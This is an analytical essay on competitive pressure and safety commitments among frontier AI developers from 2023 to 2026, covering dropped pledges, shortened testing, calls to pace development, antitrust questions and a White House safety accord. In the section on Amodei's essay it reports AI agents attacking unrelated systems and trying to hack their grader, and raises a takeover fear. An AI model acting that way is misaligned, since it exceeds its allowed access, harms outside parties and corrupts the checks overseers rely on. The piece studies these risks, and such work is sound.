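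Companies have more to lose than the couple of pounds at stake for the players, and they also have lawyers, regulators, customers and reputations to consider. Some of these might make them more careful than the players, while pressure from investors might make them less careful. The experiment can show that people sometimes match a rival's carelessness even without pressure from investors or national rivalry, but finding out how often companies do so requires looking at their past conduct.

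### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic promised in 2023 to stop training more powerful models if it couldn't put the necessary safeguards in place. In February 2026 it dropped this promise. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense for the company to make such a commitment alone while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic said that under its new policy it would delay development if it thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also said it would at least match its competitors' safety efforts and publish regular reports on its models' risks.

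Anthropic gave competition as its reason for weakening a commitment. Its rivals' policies already had clauses that would let them do something similar, and so did an earlier version of Anthropic's own policy.

| Date | Company | What it reserved or changed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | It might lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones |
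| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Whether it followed its own safety protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | It might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | It ended its promise to pause alone |

OpenAI said it would announce any such adjustment and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic had said it would acknowledge the danger and press the government to act.

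These clauses resemble the strategies that sustain restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm holds back as long as the other does. But in the model, a firm can also start holding back again when its rival does. Under the clauses in the table, a company may lower its safeguards in certain cases but doesn't have to raise them again. If one company cuts its safeguards from 80 to 40 on some scale, a second could drop to 45 and still be more protective than the first. The least careful developer could then set the standard for everyone, as in Polborn's model.

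Google is perhaps the clearest example of a leading company that became less cautious just after a rival got ahead of it. It had built capable chatbots before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, but had kept them from the public, partly because they made things up and could cause offence. In January 2023 the *New York Times* reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI. Google announced its chatbot Bard the following month.

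Governments have reasoned the same way. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, President Trump ordered officials in January 2025 to end the Biden administration's measures to regulate advanced AI. His administration's AI plan that July described a race with China. The administration thought the United States would be most likely to win if the government left companies alone.

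### How long companies test

OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had compressed the main safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that some people testing OpenAI's next model, o3, had less than a week. Testers blamed competition. One person who had worked on GPT-4 said they had found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months of testing.

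OpenAI replied that it had automated many of its tests and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation could make up for some of the lost time, but testing would have to be about 26 times as fast to fit the original six months of work into one week. Suppose testers find half of the remaining faults each month. After six months they have missed fewer than 2% of the faults, but after one week they have missed about 85%. If automation makes testing ten times as fast, they still miss about 20% in a week.

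There is no complete public record of how long each company has tested each model, so the launches in these reports may have been unusually rushed. Shorter testing is also not always worse, since a small update to a familiar model may need less testing than a new design.

The most serious allegation, made in September 2026, is that OpenAI's executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) attributes it to a *New York Times* report. If the report is right, the executives knew about a problem and went ahead anyway, and more time for testing would not have prevented that.

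### Releases that companies held back

Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but didn't release it, partly for fear of starting a race. ChatGPT's release started one a few months later, and Anthropic opened Claude to customers in March 2023. Holding Claude back delayed the race very little and let OpenAI become the best-known AI company, but Anthropic recovered and led the rankings in November 2026.

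In July 2025 Sam Altman postponed OpenAI's open-weight models for more safety tests, and the company released them in August. Anthropic went further in April 2026, when it restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that the White House had wanted to free AI companies from government constraints, but prepared to vet the most powerful models because of Mythos and others like it.

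These cases show that companies don't always give in to competitive pressure. But a company gives up less by holding back a model for a few weeks, or by selling it only to large customers, than by slowing the research that leads to the next one. For example, Anthropic's staff could keep using Mythos Preview while the public waited.

### The call to pace the frontier

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. On 12 September, Amodei called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for AI companies to slow down so that safety work could keep up.

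Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

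He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
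3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, and to find ways of checking that everybody complies.

Other leaders agreed with him within hours. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed by early afternoon, and Demis Hassabis said that evening that the direction was right but the details needed work. Fudenberg and Koh note that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing.

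Public support of this kind has not always led to restraint. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. He founded xAI the same month, and no leading developer paused. Unlike the letter, the 2026 call came from the heads of the leading companies, but it didn't commit any of them to a particular speed.

Amodei's plan also may not allow a long enough delay. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but he accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China without being overtaken by Chinese projects. Most estimates from 2026 put that lead at less than a year. The United States could perhaps slow down by somewhat more than its lead, since Chinese developers would then have less to copy, but a two-year delay would probably still need China's cooperation.

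### An agreement that might be illegal

American law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, arguing that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to such an agreement (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for one.

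The subscribers have to show that the companies agreed on something. Courts don't usually infer an agreement just because rivals behave alike, and companies may lawfully ask the government for rules even if those rules would reduce competition. The praise three executives gave a rival's essay on the day it appeared is therefore rather weak evidence of a conspiracy. A private deal to postpone the next generation of models would be much riskier legally.

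The companies couldn't count on safety as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard a case against an American engineers' society that had stopped its members from competing on price. The society argued that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings, which is close to the argument that a race makes AI unsafe. The court rejected the society's argument, reasoning that Congress had already chosen competition and that only Congress could make an exception.

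AI companies could support a slowdown just to save money. Suppose three companies each spend $10 billion on a new flagship model every six months because their customers will leave if they don't. If all three agree to release one only once a year, each saves $10 billion a year and may keep the same customers. They would want this deal even if AI were perfectly safe, so their support for it wouldn't show that they were worried about safety.

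In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and suggest how companies could hold safety talks until Washington provides real leadership. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce asked in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. If Congress or a regulator set a limit on the pace of AI development, companies would only have to obey it and wouldn't need an agreement with one another.

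### Washington's answer

Trump responded the day after Amodei's essay. He accepted that there could be guardrails but blamed unnamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said wouldn't happen, according to *While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026). He added that "whoever wins with AI wins".

Later that month Trump hosted the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards for AI while Trump resisted curbs. The two governments still agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and to set up a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) points out that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to report.

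On 26 September, just after the summit, Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes his reason for not working more closely with China: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." A hotline can help two countries avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't give either a reason to slow down.

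Three days later, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of checks on frontier models:

| Who does the checking | What they do |
|---|---|
| Staff who train and run the models | Monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems |
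| A separate internal team | Checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds |
| An outside auditor or evaluator | Assesses the controls independently |
| An independent committee of the board | Receives reports from all of the above and makes sure that problems get fixed |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no legal duties and set no limit on the speed of development, so a company still has as much to gain from building AGI first. The accord would also do little to help companies trust one another to slow down, because the auditor and the committee answer to the company they are checking, and nothing in the four layers requires them to tell its rivals how far its research has progressed.

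Basu reports that Amodei, who signed the accord, called it only "a start". David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI and did not sign the accord, treated it as evidence that the companies were already taking responsibility.

### Whether restraint protects the leaders

Sacks had earlier dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their call would be "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to shape the rules in their favour.

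In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow. The company had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doesn't think the industry can restrain itself. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone the share sale. He also objects to comparing embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, because banks obey their supervisors for fear of government penalties.

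Safety rules can favour large companies even if nobody intends this. A company with revenue of $10 billion can easily afford a team of evaluators that costs $20 million a year, but one with revenue of $15 million cannot. Smaller developers also have less say in writing the rules. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they were unhappy about a voluntary framework from a White House meeting with the largest companies in August 2026. A government could reduce this problem by publishing the rules and applying them only to developers that train very large models.

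A rule that slows a race preserves the leader's advantage if it limits how fast everyone improves, but not if it limits how capable their systems can become. Suppose the leader is at 100 on some scale of capability, a follower is at 80, and each gains 10 a month. If a rule stops everyone at 110, the leader has to wait after one month and the follower catches up after three. If the rule instead limits everyone to gaining 2 a month, the follower is still 20 behind a year later. Pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model is like the first rule, since the safety threshold stops whoever is in front.

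Amodei has asked for limits on the rate of progress, which sounds more like the second. But in November he proposed a more specific speed limit in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors with little human help. The limit would affect the leaders first, because they are closest to building such AI. His other legislative proposals are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and a wider rule on pacing.

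Sacks's dare to slow down first is a poor test of whether a company is sincere about safety, because slowing down alone is a bad move even in a stag hunt, where all players do best if they cooperate. A company that refuses may be using safety as an excuse, or it may be sincere but doubt that its rivals would follow.

### The November statement against Anthropic

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also cited a promise Anthropic dropped in February. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, and included the computer scientist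 Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The centre counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

Amodei's second essay, from the same month, defends the strategy that the statement attacks. He hopes to start a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices because they would otherwise lose staff and customers. He denies that Anthropic is trying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic for one of its practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. He also says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

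Amodei admits that this strategy has a drawback. Anthropic has more influence when it is ahead, but getting ahead also speeds up the whole field. In Gan's model, a third developer raises the risk of catastrophe from 53% to 75%. If Anthropic were that developer, its example would have to cut the risk by nearly 30% to offset the effect of its joining the race. Gan's percentages are illustrative, and nobody has measured how much Anthropic has influenced its rivals' safety or their speed.

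Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he also says that stopping is infeasible and that authoritarian states must not be first. After the change in February, outsiders have little basis for judging what evidence would make the company stop.

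### How well the models fit

The companies' policies fit the stag hunt fairly well. Several leaders have said they would prefer joint restraint, and their companies have reserved the right to do less if others do less. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each company would want to race even if it were sure the others would hold back. But a company in that position could make the same public statements, since it gives up almost nothing by supporting a slowdown until somebody agrees to one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released new leading models by mid-November, but they may have started work on those models before September, so the releases don't prove that they ignored the call to slow down.

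The link between being ahead and being careful is harder to judge. In the model of Armstrong and his co-authors, nearly level teams cut safety, while a team with a large lead can be more careful. Two of Anthropic's decisions seem to fit this pattern. The company dropped its promise to pause when the leading companies' public models were almost level, and held back Mythos Preview two months later, when it seemed to be well ahead in hacking. But Anthropic's staff had started using Mythos Preview in the same month that the company dropped the promise, so it may already have known that it was ahead. It may also have restricted the model simply because the model was unusually dangerous.

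Musk's support for pacing is just as ambiguous. His company was behind the three leaders, and a rule that slowed the most advanced developers would have helped it catch up. Amodei's company was in front and might have gained from a rule that kept everyone in place. Both men may also have been worried, and their statements don't show how much each motive counted.

Trump said that the United States was ahead by a lot in AI, and he compared warnings about the technology to hoaxes. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state far ahead should pause unless it thinks losing control would do less harm than winning safely would do good. Trump's refusal to slow down therefore follows from his low estimate of the danger, and a larger American lead would be unlikely to change his mind.

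Some documents that seem to reveal what companies believe are also weak evidence. Basu reports that Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its leaked share prospectus, but companies list every serious risk in a prospectus because investors may sue them if they leave one out. Altman said OpenAI would delay its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, so the delay would not necessarily have slowed the company down.

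Internal records would be more useful, because they could show whether managers knew of a danger and whether they mentioned a rival when they decided to go ahead. Anthropic says it has begun working with embedded evaluators, who might be able to see such records. If the evaluators published when each round of testing began and ended, and who decided to cut any round short, outsiders could compare the dates with rivals' launches.
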